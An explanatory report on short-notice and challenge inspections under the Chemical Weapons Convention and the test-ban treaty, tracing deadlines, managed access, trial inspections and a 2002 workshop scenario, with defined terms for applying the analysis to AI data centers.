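# Challenge inspections and short-notice verification timelines in arms control, and their application to AI data centers

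## What short-notice inspection is and how its speed is counted

A short-notice inspection is a visit by arms control inspectors that the host government learns about only hours or days in advance, which leaves a cheating government little time to hide violations. Two global treaties provide for such inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and a member that suspects another of keeping or making them can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the suspected member's territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions and provides for on-site inspections, in which inspectors search an area to establish whether an explosion took place there.

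Only the chemical treaty is in force. It opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, and took effect on 29 April 1997. Hungary's ratification, the sixty-fifth, had started a 180-day countdown to that date, according to Moss's *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2001). The OPCW, in The Hague, runs the treaty, and no member has yet asked it for a challenge inspection. The test-ban treaty has a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, usually called "the CTBTO" after the organization it is preparing. The commission runs monitoring stations and trains inspectors, but nobody can order a real inspection until the treaty enters into force.

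On paper, the two treaties have similar institutions. Each has a Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors, and an Executive Council, a smaller body that the members elect. The chemical treaty's council can stop an inspection, while the test-ban treaty's council must approve one before it can go ahead, and this difference affects speed.

### Declared sites, undeclared sites and the kinds of inspection

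Most inspections under the chemical treaty are routine: the Technical Secretariat makes scheduled or quota-based visits to declared sites, which imply no accusation. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the places where they store or produce them, and their chemical industries must declare production and admit inspectors, as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* sets out. By mid-June 1999, two years into the treaty, inspectors had made more than 500 visits in 29 countries, 120 of them to commercial plants, according to *Still Rudderless*, Smithson's critical review of the treaty's early record.

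A challenge inspection starts from an accusation, and the site need not have been declared. Any member can request one from the OPCW's Director-General. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, considered this right a key element of the treaty's verification. The inspectors come from the routine staff, but the Director-General must have specially designated them for challenge inspections, according to the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

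How much warning the host gets doesn't depend on whether anyone is accusing it. In a no-notice inspection, the team arrives unannounced, and the site may well be a declared one that nobody suspects. In a challenge inspection, the host learns which site will be inspected at least twelve hours before the team is due to land. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks for the UN's disarmament research institute, records that negotiators considered shortening this notice. The accusing state would at first name only the country, then name the site once the inspectors had reached the point of entry, the airport or port where they come in. West Germany wanted random checks on chemical plants that the inspectorate would pick from national registers on its own initiative, with no accusation and no timetable.

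Inspections need to reach beyond declared sites because the state under suspicion writes its own declaration. In April 1984, George Bush, then US Vice-President, told negotiators in Geneva that a state would need to know four things before it could trust a ban: that all the stocks are gone, that all the declared factories are gone, that the declared stocks are the only stocks, and that the declared factories are the only factories (Conference on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting*, 1984). Inspectors who visit listed sites can do a lot to verify the destruction of what is on the list, but almost nothing to verify that the list is complete. Bush called undeclared sites the most formidable part of the problem. Bernauer adds that a declared plant may also escape monitoring, for instance because its output falls below the threshold at which inspections begin.

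Remote monitoring does not fill these gaps for chemical weapons, because chemical shells look like ordinary shells and a plant that makes nerve agent looks much like one that makes legitimate products. The legal definition of a chemical weapon also depends partly on purpose. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. A satellite photograph cannot show whether a chemical meets those conditions, so inspectors have to go inside, look at the equipment, read the records and perhaps take samples.

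Bush argued that the risk of detection would deter violations, so the right to inspect could deter them even if states seldom used it. This is reasonable, but the risk exists only if inspectors can arrive while there is still evidence to find.

Inspections under the test-ban treaty begin with an event, such as a tremor that might have been an explosion, that a member detects through the treaty's monitoring stations or its own intelligence. The treaty has no list of declared sites to visit.

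### From "open invitation" to managed access

In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that a chemical weapons treaty might allow on-site inspections on request. The Soviet side took this to mean that the state receiving the request could refuse. The draft treaty that Bush brought to Geneva in 1984 (CD/500) removed the right to refuse for at least some sites and gave the host 48 hours' notice. Bush called the arrangement an "open invitation". Smithson writes that it shocked the international community, since until then states had checked arms control agreements with satellites and spies. The two superpowers had not yet carried out even a routine inspection of each other.

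The proposal's detailed terms, which Bernauer goes through, were more cautious than its reputation as inspection at any time and any place, with no right of refusal. The obligation covered military sites and others that a government owned or controlled. Private sites came under a separate article that let the host refuse; the drafters had in mind the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Even for government sites, a panel of five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had to start the inspection. Delegations from every political group disliked the panel because they expected it to decide on political grounds. The Soviet Union also objected that American companies would escape the obligation. In 1986 the United States extended it to any facility, private or not, that supplied its government with goods or services, but this still left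 some companies out.

In 1986 Britain proposed a compromise in which the inspected state could, in exceptional cases, offer an alternative to full access, such as partial entry or samples from around the site. The United States did not support this and preferred what it called managed access, which at that stage meant that the inspected state could point out sensitive areas and suggest how to handle them, but the inspectors could reject its suggestions. In 1987 the Soviet Union reversed its position and accepted mandatory inspections at all facilities.

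That left what Bernauer calls the "last word" problem, which is who decides when the host proposes an alternative and the accusing state finds it inadequate. Most Western and Socialist countries held that the inspection should then go ahead with full access. Others would have left the decision to the inspectors, who might come under heavy pressure, or to the Executive Council, which might delay it. At the end of 1989 the delegations had settled neither this question nor the timing. They were discussing 12 or 48 hours from the request to the inspectors' arrival at the site, and Bernauer thought it an open question whether either was realistic.

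In the summer of 1991 the United States itself pulled back, proposing rules that would bar inspectors from some sites and limit their access at others. According to the Deseret News' *U.S. eases treaty demand for open and immediate chemical arms inspections*, which relayed a New York Times report, Washington feared that other countries would use a search for chemical weapons to look at stealth aircraft and other military secrets. The U.S. Army's *Chem Inspection*, an article on the new position, maintained that the United States had consistently opposed an overly intrusive regime. The 1984 draft slightly supports that claim because it included limits, but Bush's speech hardly does, since he acknowledged that openness would have drawbacks and told the conference that his government was willing to accept them. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the United States pulled back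 because inspections had become a real possibility. Its offer carried no practical risk while Moscow refused inspections, but after 1987 inspectors might have come.

The new position, co-sponsored by Britain, Japan and Australia, kept the name "managed access" but gave it a larger role. Inspectors and hosts could negotiate for up to six and a half days over what the team would see inside the perimeter, the line around the inspected site. That October the chairman of the negotiating committee issued a four-page paper, the UN's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991), as a basis for the treaty article. Under the finished treaty, the inspected state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can cover or withhold sensitive items if it answers the suspicion by other means. "Managed access" now refers to this arrangement.

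### The parts of the delay

A notice period of 12 or 48 hours is only part of the total delay. A team could arrive the day after the request and then spend six and a half days negotiating what it may see. It therefore helps to split the delay into parts.

| Part | Begins when | Ends when | Who mostly controls its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to request | a state first suspects a violation | it submits a request | the accusing state |
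| Council decision | the request arrives | the Executive Council approves, or its chance to object runs out | the council's members |
| Notice and travel | the host learns which site is at issue | inspectors reach the point of entry | the Technical Secretariat |
| Perimeter negotiation | inspectors reach the point of entry | the perimeter is final and the team is there | host and inspectors |
| Entry | the team is at the final perimeter | inspectors enter the site | mainly the host |
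| Reporting | inspectors finish their work | members have the report | the Technical Secretariat |

The parts can overlap, so adding up the maximum for each gives too large a total. The CTBTO's *Overview of an On-Site Inspection*, for example, lists 96 hours for the council to decide and six days for the team to reach the point of entry, but both periods start with the same request. The team packs while the council deliberates, so the total is six days, not ten.

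No treaty deadline governs the decision to request an inspection, and this can easily be the longest part of the process. Intelligence agencies have to notice something, analysts have to agree on what it is, and a government has to decide that an open accusation is worth the diplomatic trouble. The government may also ask the suspected state for an explanation first. Under the 1989 draft of the chemical weapons treaty, the council would have had 24 hours to pass on such a question, the suspected state seven days to reply, and the council another 24 hours to send the answer back. The exchange could have taken nine days, and the suspected state would have known about the question from early on.

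Two intervals matter most for hiding evidence. The notice period runs from when the host learns which site inspectors will visit until they arrive at the point of entry. The access delay starts at the same moment but runs until the inspectors enter the site, so it includes the notice period, travel, perimeter negotiation and entry. The access delay better measures how much time a cheater has, but it can still understate that time, because a host that guesses the site from a diplomatic question or a leak can start hiding evidence before official notice.

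Whether an access delay is long or short depends on what the inspectors hope to find. Two days is enough time to load shells onto trucks, but probably not to dismantle a production line and remove every trace of the agent from the pipes, drains and soil. The inspection can work if removing the evidence takes longer than the access delay; otherwise, a careful cheater should be able to avoid detection. Shortening the deadline by a few hours makes little difference unless the two times are close.

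The inspectors can sometimes stop the removal before they enter. The 1989 draft let them patrol the perimeter, post people at the exits and search vehicles entering or leaving. The cheater then has only until the inspectors take up their posts at the gate to remove anything that has to leave that way, but has until they enter the building to burn, flush away or erase anything that can be destroyed inside.

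When evidence decays by itself, the time that matters starts at the event, well before anyone sends a notice. Nuclear explosions, for example, produce xenon-133, a radioactive gas with a half-life *h* of a little over five days. The fraction left after a time *t* is 2 to the power −*t*/*h*, so roughly a quarter of the gas remains after ten and a half days and about two per cent after a month. More of it therefore decays each day that a government spends deciding whether to act, and each day that the matter spends in council. The same delay does little harm when the evidence is shells in a warehouse, as long as the owner suspects nothing.

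### Terms for the AI cases

Proposals to inspect AI development at short notice raise the same question of how delay affects evidence, and discussing them requires a few more terms. A data center is a building, or a group of them, full of networked computers with their power supply and cooling. An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and developers of large AI models use thousands of them at once. A training run is the continuous computation that produces or improves a model. Its size is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in actual use, and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 30 days, perform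 about 10^25 FLOP. Twice as many chips would do the same work in 15 days if they ran as efficiently. The run produces the model weights, the set of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them as files. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

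## The Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the treaty covers who may request a challenge inspection, who can stop it and what happens to the findings. Part X of the Verification Annex, which is as binding as the articles, covers the procedure from the request to the final report. In the OPCW's edition of the full text, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, fifteen of Part X's 61 paragraphs set a limit in hours or days. The Executive Council's deadline runs from the request, most of the host's deadlines run from the inspectors' landing, and the final report's deadline runs from the end of the inspection.

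### The request

A member with doubts about another can ask questions before demanding an inspection. Under paragraph 2 of Article IX, the other state must answer within ten days. If the question goes through the Executive Council, paragraph 4 allows 24 hours to pass it on, ten days for the answer and 24 hours to send the answer back, for a total of twelve days, compared with nine in the 1989 draft. Members should try to talk whenever possible, but they need not exhaust these steps first, according to the paragraph-by-paragraph analysis on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and a government looking for evidence that can be moved has good reason to skip them.

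Before submitting a request, a state can also ask the Director-General to confirm that the Technical Secretariat could act on it immediately (Part X, paragraph 3).

The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. Under paragraph 4 of Part X, the request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also describe the suspected violation, cite the relevant treaty provisions and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's interpretation, the state can still withhold sensitive intelligence. This makes a request easier to file but makes it harder for other members to judge whether the suspicion is sound.

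The Director-General must acknowledge the request within one hour (paragraph 5). He immediately checks that it is complete, helps the requesting state correct it if it is not, and then starts preparing the inspection.

The request need not give the location of the site. Under paragraph 6, the requesting state can supply it later, possibly days later, as long as the Director-General can still give the host twelve hours' notice. Most hosts hear nothing in the meantime, but a host that sits on the Council sees the request as soon as it arrives. It then knows that it has been accused, what size and type of site is involved, and which airport the inspectors will use. In a large country, the airport can help identify the site, because paragraph 16 of Part II requires each member to choose its points of entry so that inspectors can reach any site from at least one of them within twelve hours. A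 Council member with only one suspicious plant in that part of the country can probably identify the site without the coordinates.

### Twelve hours to stop it

Paragraph 17 of Article IX gives the Council twelve hours from receipt of the request to call off the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty, and only by a three-quarter majority of all its members. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes to let the inspection proceed, and it goes ahead if at least eleven members don't vote to stop it.

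The accusing state and the accused state may not take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote. The threshold for stopping the inspection presumably stays at 31, since the wording is "all its members", so nine members can prevent a block by withholding their votes. Western European and other states hold ten of the seats. If the accuser is one of those ten and the accused sits on the Council for another region, the remaining nine can ensure the inspection goes ahead without support from other regions.

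The rule is a compromise, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether to allow each inspection, while the United States and others wanted inspections to be automatic. The negotiators kept a vote, but an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, which is the reverse of the arrangement in the test-ban treaty. To stop an inspection, delegations in The Hague would have to convene, get instructions from their capitals and find 31 votes within half a day.

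The Director-General does not wait for the Council, which follows the case throughout but, under paragraph 16, must not let its deliberations delay the inspection. Under paragraph 13 of Part X, he sends a team as soon as possible. If the requesting state gives the location along with the request, he can notify the host immediately. The team could then, in principle, land twelve hours after the request came in, just as the Council's time runs out. Trial inspections later explored whether the Secretariat could assemble and fly a team that fast in practice.

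### From notice to entry

Paragraph 15 of Article IX gives the host at least twelve hours' notice. The treaty sets no maximum in hours, but it requires the team to arrive in the minimum time possible. The Director-General tells the host and the Council the location at the same time.

The host receives the site's coordinates, to the nearest second of arc (about 31 metres of latitude) if the requesting state has them that precisely. It also receives the inspectors' names, arrival time and point of entry, and has one hour to acknowledge the information. By then it can no longer object to any of the inspectors, though none may be a national of the host or the requesting state.

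The host can get slightly earlier warning if the inspectors arrive on a chartered aircraft. Paragraph 23 of Part II requires the Secretariat to send a flight plan at least six hours before the aircraft leaves its last airfield outside the host's airspace. If the final leg takes eight hours, the host receives the plan at least fourteen hours before landing. The plan is marked as belonging to an inspection aircraft, so the host learns that inspectors are coming and where they will land, but not which site they want to see.

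Once the team lands, the two sides have to settle the perimeter. The requesting state's line must run at least ten metres outside any building and must not cut through an existing security fence (paragraph 8 of Part X). If the line breaks these rules, the inspectors redraw it. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the ten-metre gap is there because a right of access up to a line along a building's walls could become a right to go inside.

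The host has 24 hours from the landing to accept the requested perimeter or propose an alternative. Under paragraph 17, the alternative must enclose the whole of the requested perimeter, so the host can enlarge the site but cannot exclude a building from it. The new line should stay close to the requested one, and the paragraph lists ways to achieve that. According to the American analysis, however, the word "should" ultimately leaves the host free to put the line anywhere that encloses the requested area. The inspectors do their first work along the perimeter, so a wider one keeps them further from the building they came to inspect.

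The host must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing, whether or not they have agreed on a perimeter. If the host waits until the twenty-fourth hour to propose an alternative perimeter, there is no time to negotiate at the airport. The talks then take place at the perimeter, where paragraph 21 allows another 72 hours. If they fail, the host's alternative becomes the final perimeter. The host can therefore get the perimeter it wants by refusing to compromise, and the only consequence is what the inspectors later write about its cooperation.

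The 36 hours and the 72 hours add up to 108, which is also the outer limit for access in paragraph 39. Within 108 hours of landing, the inspectors must have had their safety briefing and be able to enter the requested perimeter. Adding the 12-hour minimum notice period brings the longest permitted access delay at an undeclared site to at least 120 hours, or five days, since the notice may be longer.

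Even the 108-hour limit may not hold in the United States. Paragraph 41 lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property when it grants access. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, this means the United States could follow its own legal procedures for entering private premises, which might "delay or restrict access", without breaking the treaty. The text clearly supports restricting access, since it refers to the "greatest degree of access". Reading it to allow delay is more generous, because paragraph 39 sets its own deadline with no such exception.

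### Watching the exits

During those five days the host could remove the evidence, and paragraphs 23 to 31 of Part X are meant to make that risky. Within twelve hours of the team's landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter by land, air or water. It can keep a traffic log, take photographs or film the gates. It can also use chemical detection equipment that the inspectors supply, or let some inspectors go ahead to the site and do the recording. When the full team reaches the perimeter, the host hands over its record and the inspectors take over the monitoring.

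With the shortest notice, the host does not have to record what leaves the site until 24 hours after it learns the location (12 + 12). The inspectors need not be at the gates until 48 hours after notice (12 + 36), so for up to 24 hours the only record may be the host's own.

The host's record still has some value, because a government that falsifies it has to keep the false log consistent with satellite images, truck drivers' accounts and any other evidence its accuser may hold. Falsifying the record is also a second violation, which might be easier to prove than the first. But the host only has to keep the record, not stop or search trucks. According to the American analysis, the drafters limited the duty in this way to avoid conflict with the Fourth Amendment.

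Inspectors may log, photograph and film traffic at the perimeter, working within a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside. They may also go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check that nothing is leaving there. They may inspect outgoing vehicles, but only under managed access, so the host can refuse a full inspection if it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected violation. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, American negotiators insisted on the wording "vehicular traffic" instead of "vehicles" so that nobody could claim a right to inspect every vehicle.

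Paragraph 30 leaves a wider gap. Inspectors may not search people leaving the site or their personal passenger cars, nor anyone or anything going in. Under the American analysis, personal cars include small trucks and recreational vehicles owned by individuals, but not vehicles that belong to the government, the military or a business. Exit monitoring therefore suits the heavy, bulky evidence its drafters had in mind, such as a pallet of artillery shells, but does little to stop someone from taking out a notebook, a sample vial or a hard drive.

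While the perimeter talks continue, paragraph 36 allows the team, from the moment it arrives, to run monitoring instruments and take air, soil, wastewater and wipe samples in the band outside the perimeter. If the host is burning chemicals or flushing them away indoors, the team may detect this from the fumes or wastewater, at least when the perimeter runs close to the building.

### Shorter limits for declared sites

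A site the host has already declared has a known boundary, which becomes the final perimeter without negotiation under paragraph 15. The host must bring the team there within 24 hours of landing. At most declared sites, paragraph 43 then allows no more than three hours to brief the team and discuss the inspection plan, so the team must be let in within 27 hours of landing, or 39 hours after the shortest notice. Facilities for developing chemical weapons are allowed twelve hours at the perimeter, because they have no routine inspections and so no settled rules on what inspectors may see.

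According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the purpose was to ensure that an accused site would never get more warning than it would before a routine inspection. The table lists the Web Site's figures alongside the limits for undeclared sites. "Schedules" are the treaty's three lists of chemicals, and Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous.

| Site | Team at perimeter, hours after landing | Entry, hours after landing | Entry, hours after shortest notice | Access delay in a routine inspection, hours |
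|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons production or destruction facility, Schedule 1 facility | 24 | 27 | 39 | 39 |
| Weapons storage facility, Schedule 2 plant | 24 | 27 | 39 | 51 |
| Schedule 3 plant | 24 | 27 | 39 | 123 |
| Weapons development facility | 24 | 36 | 48 | no routine inspections |
| Undeclared site | 36 | 108 | 120 | no routine inspections |

The longest delay thus applies to undeclared sites, the category Bush had called the hardest part of the problem. The five days give an innocent owner, who may never have dealt with inspectors, time to protect any military or commercial secrets, but a guilty owner gets the same amount of time.

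The faster schedule also does not apply to every declared site. Members declare a large class of ordinary chemical factories under Part IX of the annex, but these count as undeclared sites in a challenge inspection. At a plant that handles Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals, the faster schedule covers only the declared plant, not the industrial complex around it. If the requesting state draws a perimeter significantly larger than the declared one, the slower 36- and 108-hour rules apply, according to the American analysis.

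### What the inspectors may see

Once inside the site, inspectors still have to negotiate with the host under paragraphs 38 and 47 over how far they may go in any particular place, what they may do there, including whether they may take samples, and what information the host will provide. The inspectors draw up a plan after the briefing, but the host can propose changes at any stage and the team has to consider them. The team must start with the least intrusive methods it finds acceptable and use more intrusive ones only as necessary.

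Paragraph 48 lists ways a host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover stores, displays and equipment, including computers, log computers off, and switch off data displays. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to part of the site. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still learn a good deal from pipes and residues when the computers are off, because the computers are secondary to what they are checking.

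The host may also limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals from the three Schedules, or their breakdown products, are present or absent. This protects trade secrets, since a full analysis could reveal a company's process. But a new agent that is on no Schedule could pass such a test, even though it is still a banned weapon.

Another permitted measure is random selective access, where the inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings and see only those. If one building out of twenty holds the evidence and the team may enter five, a random choice has a one in four chance of including it. Inspectors with good intelligence will do better, and the host cannot know in advance which five they will pick. Even so, a guilty host that gets the number down to five has a much better chance of hiding the evidence.

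The host may also take other measures. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site adds that the treaty does not define a "sensitive installation", so the host can interpret the term broadly, and that the host can keep inspectors out of buildings altogether. On the same reading, the team needs the host's agreement for everything it does inside the perimeter, including interviewing staff, reading records and having photographs taken, all of which it has a right to do in a routine inspection. This is the view of a government that had its own sites to protect, and another member might argue for stronger inspection rights. But paragraph 47 makes access, activities and information all subject to negotiation, and it contains no procedure for breaking a deadlock.

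Under paragraph 42, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to provide another way of clearing up the concern, and paragraph 49 repeats this duty for every building, container or vehicle that the host has closed off or covered. The host might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If a hall is full of secret radar equipment, for example, the host could shroud the equipment, open the door and let the inspectors see that the hall has no tanks, pipework or ventilation of the kind that a nerve agent plant would need.

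According to the American analysis, a host that honestly tries and fails to satisfy the inspectors has still complied with the treaty. Paragraph 41 forbids the host to cite national security or its constitution to hide a violation, but the host does not have to give its reasons, so the inspectors have little way of telling whether a claimed secret is real. The treaty thus settled the "last word" problem of the 1980s by letting the host decide what the inspectors see and the inspectors decide how to describe the host's conduct.

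The requesting state's observer is in an even weaker position. The host should normally accept an observer but may refuse, and the final report then records the refusal. An accepted observer may go to the perimeter, but may go beyond it only as far as the host allows. The inspectors keep the observer informed and may follow or ignore the observer's advice. The observer can stay in touch with the requesting state's embassy throughout.

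### The 84 hours and the reports

Paragraph 57 limits the inspection to 84 hours, three and a half days, unless the host agrees to an extension. Part I of the annex defines the "period of inspection" for a routine inspection as starting when the team arrives at the site. In a challenge inspection, the period starts when the host provides access and ends when the team leaves the site, excluding the briefings before and after. A host that stalls for three days at the perimeter therefore doesn't reduce the inspectors' 84 hours.

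Time spent on disputes inside the perimeter appears to count as inspection time, because the definition excludes briefings but not negotiations. A host that can no longer delay entry can therefore still use up inspection time. It could spend ten hours disputing access to one laboratory, for example, although the inspectors would see this and they write the report.

After the inspection, the team has up to 24 hours to review its preliminary findings with the host and hand them over in writing. It then leaves the country "in the minimum time possible", with no fixed deadline. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return to its normal workplace, and the Director-General promptly passes it to both states and the Council. The host has not yet had its formal chance to ask for cuts at that point, so the Secretariat has to use its own judgement in removing confidential material.

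The host must receive the draft final report no later than 20 days after the inspection ends. It may identify information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept inside the Secretariat. The Secretariat considers the host's proposals and adopts them wherever possible, but at its own discretion. The final report goes to the Director-General no later than 30 days after the inspection ends.

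Under paragraph 59, the report summarizes in general terms what the team did and found. It also assesses how much access and cooperation the host granted and how far this allowed the team to do its job. Detailed information about the suspected violation goes into an appendix that stays with the Secretariat.

### Two timelines

The following table puts these limits on one timeline for an undeclared site with the shortest notice, starting when the host learns which site it is. It compares a cooperative host with one that uses every hour the treaty permits. The cooperative host accepts the perimeter when the team arrives and starts recording exits at once. Its site is a four-hour drive from the airport, and the briefing takes three hours. In both cases, the inspectors use their full 84 hours and all the time allowed for the debriefing and the reports, and take 24 hours to get home.

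| Step | Provision | Cooperative host | Host using every permitted hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host learns the site | Article IX, 15 | 0 h | 0 h |
| Inspectors land | Part X, 13 | 12 h | 12 h |
| Host starts recording exits | Part X, 23 | 0 h | 24 h |
| Host accepts the perimeter or proposes another | Part X, 14 and 16 | 12 h | 36 h |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter and watch the exits | Part X, 14, 19 and 25 | 28 h | 48 h |
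| Inspectors enter the site | Part X, 39 | 31 h | 120 h |
| Inspection ends | Part X, 57 | 115 h | 204 h |
| Debriefing ends | Part II, 60 | 139 h | 228 h |
| Preliminary report | Part X, 60 | 235 h (day 10) | 324 h (day 14) |
| Draft final report | Part X, 61 | day 25 | day 29 |
| Final report | Part X, 61 | day 35 | day 39 |

The team spends 12 of the cooperative host's 31 hours at the airport after landing. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, paragraph 14 guarantees the inspectors that time for rest and equipment checks. The paragraph does not clearly forbid an earlier start if both sides want one, in which case the team could be inside after 19 hours.

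The obstructive host delays entry by 89 hours, which could determine whether any evidence is left. The result becomes public only slightly later, in the sixth week instead of the fifth.

### What the Council can do with the report

The Director-General sends the final report to every member of the treaty. He also sends the Council written assessments from the accuser and the accused, along with any views other members offer, and then shares these with the remaining members. The Council must review the report as soon as it receives it, but the treaty sets no deadline for finishing the review.

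Paragraph 22 of Article IX requires the Council to address whether anyone has broken the treaty, whether the request fell within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask. The requesting and inspected states may both take part in this review, although neither could take part in the vote on stopping the inspection.

The word "address" was a compromise between certain developing countries, which wanted an international body to rule on violations, and the United States and others, which wanted each government to judge for itself. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the Council can discuss a member's concern but has no special power to declare that a violation has occurred. It has only its ordinary powers under Article VIII, and its decisions on matters of substance ordinarily need two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. Fourteen members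 can therefore block any action, whatever the report finds.

If enough of its members agree, the Council can ask the offending state to correct the violation by a set date and recommend measures to the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all members. If it concludes that the accuser abused its right, it must consider whether to charge that state for part of the inspection. When a state ignores the Council's request, Article XII allows the Conference to restrict or suspend its rights under the treaty. In cases of serious damage to the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures to the members, such as joint sanctions. In particularly grave cases, the Conference takes the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the case is also urgent, the Executive Council takes it there directly.

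## What trial challenge inspections showed about the deadlines

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence on whether the timetable works comes from exercises. These suggest that inspectors can meet most of the deadlines that depend on them, though with little time to spare. The longest part of the access delay is the wait between reaching the perimeter and entering the site, which depends almost entirely on the host.

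Governments began running trial challenge inspections before they had finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists a Spanish report on one, dated June 1992, among the negotiators' papers. By 2002 other countries, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and South Africa, had also run trials, according to the proceedings of an expert workshop, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002). OPCW inspectors joined some of these trials, and the OPCW also held its own. Its *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) lists twelve exercises between February 1998 and October 2002, five of them at British military sites.

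### What the field trials tested

The British trials mainly tested how a host can protect legitimate secrets, and showed less about how inspectors can find illegitimate ones. John Walker, an arms control official at the Foreign Office, summarized the results for the workshop. His main lesson was that a host can give inspectors some access to any building, however sensitive, if it has prepared the site carefully. This should reassure governments that share the fears behind the American retreat of 1991. But his summary gives no preparation times, so it doesn't show whether a host needs anything like five days.

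The trials also showed that when hosts were too helpful, inspectors grew suspicious and felt they were being led. In one British trial, the person playing the requesting state's observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect, and the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information.

Another trial, at a commercial chemical plant, coincided with a shift change. Tucker reports that dozens of vehicles left the site, far more than the team could check, so it concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

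In October 1999 ten inspectors held a mock inspection at an industrial plant in São Paulo. The OPCW reports that they took samples and analysed them with their own approved equipment in the short time available. Language caused more trouble in a mock inspection in Brazil, presumably the same one. Some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 per cent of what they heard.

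Tucker wrote in 2002 that all the trials so far had used small teams of roughly ten people, which left the logistics of a large inspection untested. The OPCW list includes an exception, a military field exercise with 42 inspectors at Wassenaar in September 1999. Another exercise, at Coevorden in October 2002, had 29. But both places are in the Netherlands, where the inspectors are based, so neither exercise required flying a large team and its equipment to a site at short notice.

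### The 2002 workshop: from the request to the gate

The Center for Nonproliferation Studies workshop brought together 28 experts from eight countries in Washington in May 2002, including government officials, an OPCW inspector and a former UN weapons inspector. They worked through a fictional case in which the United States accuses a small republic of making nerve agent at an undeclared chemical complex. The complex covers about 700 acres and has some 50 structures, and the Technical Secretariat decides that the inspection needs 30 inspectors. The times below come from this scenario, so they reflect what informed people considered plausible rather than measured times.

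| Scenario time | Event | Hours after the host learns the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July, 07:45 | The United States submits its request | −20 |
| 2 July, 04:00 | The host learns the site | 0 |
| 2 July, 17:00 | An advance team of four lands | 13 |
| 3 July, 21:00 | The host finishes checking equipment and agrees the perimeter | 41 |
| 4 July, 02:00 | The whole team reaches the perimeter | 46 |
| 4 July, 05:00 | The briefing ends | 49 |
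| 7 July, 05:00 | The host lets the team in | 121 |
| 10 July, 17:00 | The inspection ends | 205 |

Flights cause the first delay in the scenario. Two airlines fly daily to the republic's capital, but each can take only ten inspectors per flight, and no charter aircraft is available that week. The team arrives in four groups over about 26 hours, and all six tonnes of its equipment come on the second day. According to Tucker, governments had discussed buying aircraft for the OPCW during the treaty talks and the preparations that followed, and the Secretariat later looked into chartering some from the UN World Food Programme, but both options were too expensive. The OPCW thought in 2003 that a real case might need up to 50 inspectors, and that such a team probably could not find enough seats on scheduled flights.

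The Secretariat estimated that preparing the equipment alone takes just under 24 hours, so a full team could not realistically land twelve hours after the request, the fastest case on paper. A slow departure doesn't violate the rules, because the twelve hours are the minimum notice for the host, not a deadline for the inspectors. It also doesn't lengthen the official notice period if the requesting state withholds the location until the team is almost ready to land.

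The workshop's participants doubted that withholding it would achieve much, because they expected the accused government to hear of the request from a Council member or notice the preparations. A government that is violating the treaty already knows where the violation is. In the scenario, the accused government could have had 33 hours' warning before the inspectors landed, instead of 13.

As a remedy, they favoured a small advance team with enough people to watch each entrance and one to spare. The fictional complex has four gates, so its advance team of four is one person short. The team still might have reached the site on the first evening, since the drive takes five hours. But the host insists that nobody leave the airport until the other inspectors have landed and the host has examined the equipment. The inspectors therefore lose up to 28 hours of exit monitoring. The host breaks no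 rule, because the full team reaches the perimeter 33 hours after the first landing, within the 36-hour limit.

In the meantime, only the host records what leaves the site. According to Tucker, the OPCW regarded this procedure as "utterly lacking in credibility".

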